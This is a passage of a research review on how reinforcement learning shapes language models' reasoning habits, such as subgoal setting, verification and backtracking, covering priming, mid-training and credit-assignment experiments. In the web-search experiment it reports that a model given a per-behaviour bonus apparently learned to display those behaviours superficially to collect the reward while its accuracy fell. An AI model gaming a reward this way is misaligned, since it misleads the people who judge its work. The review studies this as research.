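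The experiment gives the best reason to take stated plans seriously. But changing a plan changes all the text that follows, so the measured effect includes the effects of that later text. The experiment also shows only what the sentences do in a model that is already trained, not how the model learned to write them.

Bogdan and colleagues' second method estimates how much one sentence depends on an earlier one by hiding the earlier sentence from the model's attention and measuring how much the predicted tokens of the later sentence change. Lee and colleagues compared these scores with their own graphs for QwQ-32B on the mathematics problems. The scores predicted the graphs' edges better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that links each step to the ones just before it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the dependencies inside the model don't match the connections in the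 text.

This mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to infer the model's computation from its traces. It does not weaken the resampling result, which concerns final answers and uses no attention scores. Errors in the graphs could also explain part of the mismatch, since a Gemini model drew most of their edges and agreed only moderately well with human annotators.

The graphs suggest that much of a trace never feeds into the answer. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the steps that another model judged wrong had no path to the final answer, mostly because the reasoning model abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. Subgoals on abandoned lines of work presumably go unused too, but a simple count of subgoals still includes them.

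Corrections appear to be more useful. When a reasoning model explicitly corrected a step soon after writing it, 84% of the corrected steps were right, compared with 64% of the originals. About 20% of the corrected steps fed into a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. These figures still rest on connections in the text, so they are weaker evidence than a resampling experiment would give.

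### Decomposition that leaves no words

Every method so far reads the text, but a model can decompose a problem without saying so. In the version with only numbered sums, the model makes 5, then 8, then 32, as it does in the full trace. It may have picked 8 as a target before writing anything, or it may have reached it by luck. The text is the same in both cases, so neither a labelling rule nor the expression trees that Park and colleagues use, which ignore the wording, can tell them apart.

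How much of its method a model states can also change during training while the method stays much the same. Gandhi and colleagues noticed this with verification. Qwen-2.5-3B at first commented on its attempts, for instance that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high. Later in training it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without evaluating them in words. It was presumably still comparing results with the target, since it stopped at the right answer. A classifier that looks for stated checks would detect fewer of them. The same could happen with subgoals, so a falling count does not establish that a model has stopped decomposing problems, and a rising count may mean only that it has started to describe what it already did.

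These methods need the full trace, and developers of the strongest models rarely publish one. All the reasoning models in the ReasoningFlow study have open weights, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that closed models may behave differently. A published summary is a poor substitute for the trace because it may present a disorganized search as an orderly list of steps and add subgoals that the model never stated.

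## How these behaviours change over a training run

Much of the interest in these habits dates from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that gave RL-Zero its name. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training. The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, far more than the models in most of these experiments. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the responses to each question with one another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format. The prompt asked the model to reason before answering but did not suggest how. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

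### The words DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek's researchers tracked changes in the reasoning itself by counting ten words that suggest reflection, chosen by three experts: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

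*DeepSeek-R1* calls this sudden increase an "aha moment" and illustrates it with a response from partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and starts squaring again. This counts as backtracking, but the excerpt contains no stated subgoal, and it ends while the second attempt is still repeating the algebra of the first.

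The timing of the increase is also hard to interpret. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The spikes in "wait" began at about the same time. The model may have learned a new form of reflection at that point, or the longer limit may have given it more room for one it already used.

None of the ten words identifies a subgoal, since a model can write "I need to make 8" without using any of them. DeepSeek's counts are therefore at most evidence about checking and backtracking. That evidence is rough, because "but" and "however" are common in all kinds of writing.

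### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, soon challenged the idea that this reflection was new. They gave 500 competition-style mathematics questions to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base itself. They counted a response as reflective only if GPT-4o-mini judged it reflective and it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "double-check" or "think again". They left "wait" and "try again" off the list because both often appeared where the model wasn't reconsidering anything.

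Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, reflected on some questions. In one response, DeepSeek-V3-Base interrupted a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction suggests the model was imitating informal writing from its training data. In another response, it proposed using an identity repeatedly "to simplify the left-hand side of the equation", which comes close to stating a subgoal.

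The measure counts a question if any one of eight responses to it contains reflection, so a model that reflects in 5% of its responses would reflect at least once on about 34% of questions. The result therefore shows that the behaviour existed before reinforcement learning, but not that it was common. Liu and colleagues agree that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model.

The wording also differed between model families. Qwen models tended to use "check again" and "double-check", Llama models often wrote "think again", and the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate" or "verify again". Liu and colleagues suspect that these differences come from pretraining data, which would mean that at least the phrasing of these habits was learned before reinforcement learning.

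They also found that R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model, an eightfold increase. If DeepSeek's five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words is a count per response, those words may not have become more frequent relative to the rest of the text. The comparison is only approximate because the two groups may have used different questions.

More reflection did not reliably mean better answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, since each comparison was between responses to the same question. But a model may reflect because its first attempt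 has gone wrong, which would put the reflective responses at a disadvantage.

This comparison resembles the one that determines which features GRPO reinforces. It suggests that by the end of training, the reward encouraged reflection on only some of these questions. Reflection may have been more useful earlier in the run, when the model made more mistakes it could catch.

A model's score at the start of training depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the questions, and 0.0% when the questions were placed in DeepSeek's prompt template. A steep rise early in a run may therefore partly reflect the model adapting to an unfamiliar prompt.

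### Ten base models, several different curves

A single run can't show whether other models would develop the same habits, so Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They used GRPO, about 8,000 mathematics problems per model, and a reward for correctness alone. During training, they used GPT-4o to check the models' responses to OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, for subgoal setting, verification, backtracking and enumeration (working through all possible cases). Enumeration replaced backward chaining, which the researchers considered irrelevant to these problems.

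They describe the curves for eight of the models. The accuracy figures below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, before and after training.

| Base model | Subgoal setting | Other behaviours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Up four- to fivefold | Verification and enumeration grew noticeably | 12.1% → 20.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Up four- to fivefold | Verification and enumeration grew noticeably | 18.5% → 36.1% |
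| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Little change | Verification and enumeration up three- to fourfold | 11.3% → 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Little change | Verification and enumeration up three- to fourfold | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Little change | Verification and backtracking from almost 0% to about 50% | 27.6% → 49.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Little change | Common from the start | 40.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Little change | Common from the start | 45.9% → 61.9% |
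| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Rare throughout | Rare throughout | 5.3% → 18.6% |

Subgoal setting grew most in the two smallest models, while verification grew most in larger models from other families. Combining the behaviours into a single "reasoning" curve would hide this difference. Because of this difference, evidence about reflection, including the DeepSeek word counts and the reply to them, may not apply to subgoal setting.

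The small Qwen models already set subgoals in some responses at the start of the run. Zeng and colleagues measured the share of responses that contain the behaviour, and this share grew fourfold, so it was at most 25% at the start. The behaviour may also have been fairly basic. Their definition of subgoal setting is as broad as the one Zhang and colleagues use, so a very small model could meet it just by learning to write an ordinary worked solution.

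The flat curves are just as ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues attribute them to the larger models' existing ability to reason step by step. If most of a model's responses contain a subgoal before training, that share has little room to rise, even if the model goes from stating one subgoal per response to stating five.

Mistral-Small-24B comes closest to a behaviour appearing from nothing, and Zeng and colleagues write that its reflection emerged "from scratch". But a behaviour that starts at almost 0% can still appear many times during training. Each batch in their experiments contained 1,024 problems with eight responses each. If only one response in 200 included a check, each batch would still have about 40 examples, enough for GRPO to strengthen the habit if checking helps.

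Accuracy also rose in models whose use of the four behaviours hardly changed. Qwen-2.5-7B gained 15 percentage points. Mistral-7B-v0.1 went from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, although it rarely showed any of these behaviours and some of its output was gibberish. When trained on harder problems, it rarely found a correct answer, and its responses grew longer while its accuracy fell. The theory predicts this kind of failure when successes are too rare.

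Differences between the models' curves may partly come from differences in their training problems and prompts. Llama, DeepSeek-Math and the smaller Mistral trained on easier problems than most of the others. Some of the weaker models, including the two smallest Qwen models, received a prompt that ended with "Let's think step by step", while the stronger ones received a more detailed prompt.

Zeng and colleagues also found that keyword counts can miss real changes in reasoning behaviour. They tracked DeepSeek-Math-7B with GPT-4o and with a list of keywords that included "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively". The keyword count stayed low and almost flat, while the reasoning behaviours identified with GPT-4o clearly increased. When the researchers read the responses, they found checks that used none of the keywords, such as recalculating a dot product before using it to find an angle. Keyword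 counts can also include words that have nothing to do with reflection.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also changed how these behaviours developed. Zeng and colleagues first trained Mistral-Small-24B for 100 or 500 steps on short, polished solutions. These versions started reinforcement learning more accurate than the version trained directly from the base model, but ended less accurate. With 100 steps of fine-tuning, enumeration, verification and backtracking all reached lower peaks. With 500, enumeration and verification declined later in the reinforcement learning run. Polished solutions usually leave out failed attempts, so training on them probably made the model less likely to sample the verification and backtracking that reinforcement learning could have strengthened.

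### More subgoals in shorter traces

In many of these runs, the behaviours became more common as responses got longer, so it is hard to tell whether the models changed their method or just wrote more. In Apriel-Reasoner, by contrast, the share of steps that set a subgoal nearly tripled (see the previous section) while traces became 30–50% shorter than the starting model's.

The model appears to have set two to three times as many subgoals per trace as training progressed, even though its traces became shorter. Subgoals made up a higher share of the traces, and the number of steps per trace may have changed fairly little, since the steps in correct responses also became about a third shorter. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different sets of responses.

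Pardinas and colleagues also penalized responses that approached the 16,000-token limit, though less strongly for correct answers to hard problems. The penalty may have encouraged the model to cut repetition and keep useful steps, including stated subgoals. They started with a model that had never undergone reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to attribute the change to this stage of training. But comparing two snapshots doesn't show when in the run the change happened.

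### A claim about two phases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that models trained by reinforcement learning first become reliable at small operations such as arithmetic and substitution, and then improve mainly by exploring different high-level strategies. In their view, reinforcement learning rediscovers a division between planning and execution that the model inherited from human-written solutions in its pretraining data.

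To test this, the researchers had to separate planning from execution in the text. They extracted sequences of three to five words from successful solutions. A second model converted each sequence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm grouped sequences with similar meanings. The researchers then counted how many solutions contained at least one sequence from each group and kept the top 20% of groups. Tokens inside the sequences in these groups, which they call *strategic grams*, count as planning tokens, and all other tokens count as execution tokens.

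The procedure is based on the idea that strategic phrases are common across many solutions but rare within any one of them, but it tests only whether they are common across solutions. The published list includes "first need to" and "let's backtrack", but also single words such as "but", "so", "since" and "now", which could easily appear many times in one solution and are shorter than the three-word minimum.

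Wang and colleagues then measured two kinds of entropy, both of which use the same formula:

> entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For *token entropy*, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. After "30 − 25 =", a competent model is almost certain of the next token, so the entropy is close to zero. At the start of a sentence, many continuations are plausible, so the entropy is higher.

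For *semantic entropy*, pᵢ is phrase i's share of all the strategic phrases in the model's responses, so the entropy measures how varied those phrases are. It is 2 bits if the responses contain four phrases equally often, and close to zero if one phrase makes up almost all the occurrences.

In the first phase, the model becomes more confident about execution tokens, and their entropy falls. In the second, it uses a wider variety of strategic phrases, and its responses become longer and more accurate. Average token entropy can fall throughout both phases because execution tokens greatly outnumber planning tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against treating a fall in token entropy as a sign that the model has stopped exploring.

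The paper describes the pattern as consistent across eight language and vision-language models, but its appendix lists many exceptions. The first phase was brief or absent in four models: two vision-language models, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Llama-3.1-8B-Base went through the first phase but never moved on to exploring strategies, and its performance stagnated and then declined. That leaves at most three models with both phases in the expected order.

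The four models that largely skipped the first phase had already been instruction-tuned or trained on reasoning traces, so they may have had little left to learn about basic operations. The order of events in a run seems to depend heavily on what the model has learned beforehand.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort failed responses into planning errors and other errors, such as mistakes in calculation. Planning errors fell more than the others, which is better evidence of improved strategy than a change in phrasing. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall at all, although the first phase is supposed to make a model procedurally reliable. The researchers suggest that better execution can't make up for a bad plan. The model may also have become more confident in its execution without becoming more accurate.

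The main difficulty in using semantic entropy to track subgoal setting is that the strategic phrases serve several purposes. Wang and colleagues group them into deduction, branching and backtracking, and their list includes "we can conclude", "let me verify" and "wait, that's not right". Suppose a model's responses contain "first need to" 80 times and "let me verify" 20 times, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.72 bits. If responses later in training contain "first need to", "let me verify", "wait" and "alternatively" 80 times each, the entropy rises to 2 bits, but the number of subgoal phrases stays the same. Conversely, if every phrase became twice as common, the model would state twice as many subgoals and the entropy would not change.

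Wang and colleagues checked their method by randomly removing 30% of the phrases, and the entropy curves kept their shape. This makes the overall trend more credible, but it also means the curves could look much the same without the subgoal phrases. Counting phrases such as "need to find" and "goal is to" separately during training would come closer to measuring subgoal setting.

### Giving planning phrases more credit

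Curves can show that planning phrases and accuracy rise together, but not that one causes the other. Wang and colleagues went a step further and changed the training signal. Their algorithm, HICRA (Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment), adjusts the advantage of every planning token and leaves other tokens alone:

> new advantage = advantage + 0.2 × |advantage|

HICRA increases the credit for planning tokens in correct responses by 20% and reduces the penalty for those in incorrect responses by 20%. It modifies a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so in a group of eight responses with three correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each incorrect one has −0.375. HICRA changes these to +0.75 and −0.30 for planning tokens.

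This adjustment favours planning phrases even when they do not affect the answer. Suppose all eight responses contain "first need to" once. Under GRPO, the advantages cancel (3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0). Under HICRA, they total 3 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.30 = +0.75, so the phrase becomes more common. An increase in planning phrases under HICRA is therefore partly built into the method, and accuracy is the informative measure.

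Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher with HICRA than with GRPO on all six mathematics benchmarks, including 31.0% against 24.9% on AIME 2024 and 89.0% against 83.0% on MATH500. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored higher with HICRA on five of the six. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored slightly higher with HICRA on four benchmarks and slightly lower on two. Wang and colleagues report these scores without margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

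For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, HICRA also beat GRPO on all six benchmarks. But Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that other researchers had trained with a different method, matched HICRA's scores exactly on four of them and beat it on a fifth. Extra credit for planning phrases may help, but other changes to training can apparently achieve about as much.

The researchers also tried rewarding variety in all tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, this raised token entropy and made responses longer, but accuracy stagnated. So HICRA's benefit probably doesn't come from more varied output in general. A stricter control would give the same extra credit to an equal number of ordinary words, to test whether the benefit depends on planning phrases or just on reweighting some tokens.

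HICRA is a partial causal test of the value of planning language. Because it gives the same boost to "so", "wait" and "first need to", its results don't show whether stated subgoals contributed to the gain. A version that boosted only subgoal phrases could test that directly.

All of these measurements come from models answering single questions, mostly in mathematics. Apriel-Reasoner's training included function calling, in which a model calls an outside program, but those tasks lasted only one turn, and Pardinas and colleagues counted subgoals on competition mathematics. Wang and colleagues mention tool-using agents only as a subject for future work. An agent that works over many turns could reveal subgoals through its actions as well as its words, for example by locating a file before editing it. Curves based on single answers can't show whether training makes such behaviour more common.

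## Experiments that change the model before reinforcement learning

To test whether a model needs a habit in order to improve, researchers can change its habits, apply the same reinforcement learning to the changed and unchanged versions, and compare the results. Gandhi and colleagues did this in March 2025, and several groups have since tried variations.

### One game, two models

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles, half with three numbers and half with four. Each model received 250 steps of PPO, with four responses to each prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

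Before any of this training, Qwen showed all four behaviours (subgoal setting, backward chaining, verification and backtracking) substantially more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama-3.2-3B showed little sign of the behaviours at any point in its training run.

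This comparison can't isolate the cause, because Qwen and Llama also differ in pretraining data, arithmetic ability and much else. The researchers therefore added the behaviours to Llama and trained it again.

### Priming with chosen behaviours

*Priming* is a small amount of fine-tuning on chosen behaviours before reinforcement learning begins. For each kind of behaviour they wanted to instil, Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles, telling it which behaviours to use and prohibiting the others. They fine-tuned on 1,000 of the solutions, going through them five times, and kept the other 200 for evaluation.

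They made seven sets, two of them controls without any reasoning, and added a version of the all-behaviours set that contained only wrong solutions.

| Content of the priming examples | Llama after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| All four behaviours | Large gain, matching or exceeding Qwen |
| Backtracking only | Large gain |
| Backtracking and verification | Large gain |
| Backtracking and subgoal setting | Large gain; subgoal setting persists |
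| Backtracking and backward chaining | Large gain; backward chaining persists |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35%, like unprimed Llama |
| Placeholder text as long as the all-behaviours traces | About 30–35%, like unprimed Llama |
| All four behaviours, wrong solutions only | Same accuracy as with correct solutions |

The placeholder result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Llama only needed training to produce longer outputs. Priming can also remove existing behaviours. After fine-tuning on empty reasoning, Qwen stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

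The result with wrong solutions suggests that Llama did not benefit mainly from seeing correct answers. But a Countdown solution can be wrong only in its last line, and the earlier lines can still be useful examples of using the given numbers, doing the arithmetic correctly, and abandoning a total that misses the target.

Both controls use traces with no reasoning, not even ordinary working, so some of the gain from traces full of deliberate search could come from seeing any sensible working at all. All five behavioural sets also include backtracking, so the experiments don't test subgoal setting without it.

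### Why training weakened subgoal setting

When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining as the model's accuracy improved. When the priming examples instead paired backtracking with only subgoal setting or only backward chaining, the paired behaviour persisted through training.

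Subgoals may have faded because the puzzles were too small for planning to matter. A three-number puzzle allows 27 sequences of steps and a four-number puzzle allows 486, not counting those that involve division or negative results. If an attempt takes about 25 tokens, a response has room for about 40 attempts. That is enough to try every sequence for a three-number puzzle, but less than a tenth of those for a four-number one. If this explanation is right, subgoals should have faded mostly on the three-number puzzles. Counting subgoals separately for the two sizes would test this.

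Failed attempts also did not reduce the reward. A response that reached 32 on its thirtieth attempt earned the same reward as one that reached it by planning, as long as it fitted within the token limit. A penalty for length should therefore favour subgoals. The rise in subgoals in Apriel-Reasoner, whose developers penalized long responses, fits this prediction, but that was a larger model working on competition mathematics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

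Or the model may have kept choosing subgoals but stopped writing them down, as Qwen did with some of its checks. A model that still aimed for 8 without writing it down should need fewer attempts than one that combined numbers blindly. This difference could be visible in the traces, though not in the average counts of each behaviour.

None of these explanations is enough by itself, because the puzzles, the reward and the classifier were the same when subgoal setting was paired only with backtracking. The mixture must matter too. The most obvious difference is verification, which Claude was not allowed to use in the paired examples. A model that can try a combination, compare the result with the target and start again already has a complete method for small puzzles, so stating a subgoal uses tokens without adding much. Without explicit checks, a stated subgoal may be more useful because it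 gives the model something to compare its intermediate results with.

Subgoals may also have persisted in the paired condition without being useful. If priming led almost every response to state a subgoal, training would have had few responses without one for comparison. To tell whether subgoals helped, researchers would need the success rates of responses with and without them on the same puzzles. Priming a model with backtracking, verification and subgoal setting, but not backward chaining, would show whether verification displaces subgoals.

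Gandhi and colleagues expect which behaviours survive training to depend on the task. Results on mathematics support this, since subgoal setting grew in the two smallest Qwen models that Zeng and colleagues trained, although Zeng and colleagues defined it more broadly. The suppression result is good evidence that outcome rewards don't automatically increase explicit subgoal setting, but much weaker evidence that they reduce subgoal setting in general, because it comes from one small model playing one game.

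### Varying the amount of backtracking

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (May 2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues primed models on sensible solutions that contain no backtracking, a control that the first experiment lacked. They used a program to write the examples so they could set the exact number of dead ends. For Countdown and Sudoku, the program searched for a solution, wrote out the path to it, and added the chosen number of dead ends. For ARC-1D, in which the solver must infer how a row of numbers changes, the program tried hand-written rules.

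They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on these examples and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's final accuracy by the number of backtracks in each priming example.

| Task and model | None | One | Two (five for Sudoku) | Three (ten for Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
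| ARC-1D, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

On Countdown, examples with one backtrack each raised every model's final accuracy by at least 20 percentage points over examples with none. This supports the earlier finding with a better control and harder puzzles of four to six numbers. But adding more backtracks soon lowered accuracy, and with three, both Qwen models did worse than with none. On ARC-1D, every model did best with no backtracking.

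Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems call for more backtracking in the examples. The pattern fits all three of their tasks, but that is a small sample, and some results are erratic. Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.9% on Sudoku after priming with five backtracks and 0.0% with either one or ten, while the 7B version had no such collapses. The zeros look more like the result of unstable training runs than evidence that five backtracks is the right number.

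The program's Sudoku examples contained complete, correct solutions, so priming on them taught the model how to solve Sudoku as well as how to backtrack from a mistake. Without priming, Qwen2.5-3B solved none of the test puzzles, and during reinforcement learning its reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for a wrong answer in the right format. Priming on only the examples with no backtracking raised its accuracy to 14.4%.

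In another test, the researchers shuffled the examples so that each problem was paired with the solution to another. The traces kept their structure, including the backtracking, but the models scored 0.0% after reinforcement learning. The researchers inspected the output and found that the models had learned the false pairings too firmly to unlearn them. So priming on wrong answers can work, but the reasoning still has to be about the problem in the prompt.

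*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, another comparison from the spring of 2025, similarly reports that models trained to backtrack could discover new solution strategies under GRPO, while models without backtracking made limited or mixed gains.

### Priming for web search

The same approach has worked for web search, a task very different from arithmetic. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, trained models to answer questions through repeated searches. To find useful behaviours, they took 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B answered wrongly, and had Gemini models compare the two attempts at each question. The comparisons pointed to four behaviours: checking information across sources, judging how reliable a source is, changing the search strategy as results come in,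 and recovering from mistakes.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on Gemini attempts that showed all four behaviours, and applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer. The resulting model averaged 22.3% on three web benchmarks, compared with 13.9% after reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on attempts chosen for their correct answers gave 20.0%, so selecting for behaviour added only a little to the benefit of imitating a stronger model. The gain over correct-answer examples was about the same for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where averaging the three benchmark scores gives 19.9% against 17.4%.

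Priming on wrong solutions again worked about as well as priming on correct ones. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B reached 23.5% when all the priming attempts had failed and 23.6% when all had succeeded, although the version primed on failures had scored 2 points lower before reinforcement learning. Priming on only one behaviour, checking information, gave 17.4%, while an equally large set with all four behaviours gave 19.7%.

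Attempts with all four behaviours were also longer, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 3.9 for the attempts chosen for correct answers. The researchers equalized the total number of steps in the training data but did not control for the length of each attempt, so some of the benefit may come from teaching the model to keep searching.

Without priming, most of the behaviours became rarer under reinforcement learning. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's attempts that recovered from a mistake fell from 39.7% to 11.2%, while its average score rose from 7.7% to 13.9%. So a model can improve while using apparently helpful behaviours less. Some of the drop in recoveries might be harmless, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to recover from, but the share of attempts that judged the reliability of sources also fell, from 18.1% to 9.8%.

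Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviours directly, with a bonus of 0.1 for each one that appeared. The model produced more of them, and recovery from mistakes rose to 86.5%. But it scored only 7.8% on GAIA, one of the three benchmarks, well below the model rewarded for answers alone. The researchers suspect that it learned to imitate the behaviours superficially to get the bonus. A high count of any behaviour, including subgoal setting, is therefore not reliable evidence of better reasoning.

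### Changing what the model reads

Priming on Countdown solutions may work only because the examples closely resemble the test. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to teach Llama the behaviours with general mathematical text. They first used Qwen-2.5-32B to identify the four behaviours in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification in particular were rare, probably because people usually publish the solution and leave out failed attempts.

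They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that showed the behaviours and one from documents that showed almost none of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on the first set and reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama did about as well as Qwen-2.5-3B and kept using the behaviours throughout. Llama trained the same way with the second set improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

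This result is stronger than that of the priming experiment because both sets had the same format, size and rewriting model, and the behaviours carried over from general mathematics to a number game. But according to the paper's appendix, the researchers told Qwen-2.5-32B to make sure the rewritten thoughts in the first set contained the behaviours, and left that instruction out for the second. The rewriting model could have added much of the backtracking that Llama learned from. The experiment therefore shows that text rich in these behaviours helps, but not that existing web pages contain enough of them to have the same effect.

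*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) argues that experiments inserting artificial traces of such behaviours during mid-training have used small datasets and narrow tasks, which leaves open how far the approach scales.

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, June 2025) reported a much larger attempt to repair Llama through mid-training. When the team first trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on mathematics problems, it typically gave a final answer at once and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Qwen2.5-3B, with the same training, wrote coherent solutions that gradually became longer. The problems may have been too hard for Llama, though. They came from the set that Zeng and colleagues compiled for Qwen. Zeng and colleagues trained their own Llama model on easier problems, and its accuracy doubled.

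Wang and colleagues then trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of different kinds of text before reinforcement learning. Good mathematical web pages helped considerably, but FineMath-4plus, another mathematical collection, helped only marginally and led to the same runaway repetition. Adding short worked solutions to the good web pages made no further difference at first. Adding long reasoning traces, which often include reflection and backtracking, improved the results but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and jumps in response length. The researchers stabilized training by raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

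Their final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion tokens of a mixture that included worked solutions. They made three versions, with short solutions, long traces or both. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version with long traces was the weakest of the three, averaging 23.5% on four mathematics tests, compared with 25.5% for the version with short solutions and 27.3% for the version with both. After reinforcement learning, it performed slightly better than the other two and about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. As in the web-search experiment, the score before reinforcement learning poorly predicted the score afterwards.

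Wang and colleagues used more than 26,000 times as many tokens as the Countdown experiment. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Countdown needs only arithmetic and a way to search, while competition mathematics also needs knowledge, which mathematical web pages can supply. *OctoThinker* compares kinds of text rather than individual behaviours, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from habits such as backtracking. But its results make it unlikely that a lack of those habits was Llama's only problem.

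*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers controlled every stage of training, including pre-training. With the same training budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on hard problems unlike those in training.

### Reflection during pretraining

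If the starting habits matter, it also matters when a model picks them up. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested this on 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each version a problem and reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,", and checked whether the model recovered.

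In one setting, another model had planted the error. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 could already notice some planted errors after 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its pretraining. In one response it continued, "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer. Across six sets of problems and 40 versions, 231 of the 240 combinations produced at least one recovery, meaning a correct answer, even if the model never mentioned the error. This is a low threshold, since some sets contained thousands of problems. It is more convincing that the models pointed out errors explicitly more often, and recovered more often, as pretraining went on.

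Correcting their own mistakes was harder for the models. For this test, the researchers kept only questions that every version of the same size had answered wrongly. The models recovered at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. More pretraining clearly made them more likely to admit a mistake, but on most of the sets it was only weakly related to whether they then found the right answer. On one set of programming problems, the models began admitting mistakes well before they began correcting them.

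These versions of OLMo-2 had seen no reinforcement learning, and many were still in the first stage of pretraining, on mostly ordinary web data. So a model can learn to reflect without synthetic reasoning traces and without being rewarded for correct answers. But the researchers supplied both the mistake and the "Wait," that prompted the model to reconsider, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often it would do so on its own. The experiment also did not test subgoals, and a model could learn to notice mistakes long before it learned to choose useful subgoals, or the other way round.

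### Does the behaviour have to come first?

Gandhi and colleagues call the behaviours a causal factor in later improvement, and their experiments support this for Countdown. They changed the behaviours, kept the reinforcement learning the same, and got very different results. The web-search experiment extends the finding to another task, but none of these groups primed a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

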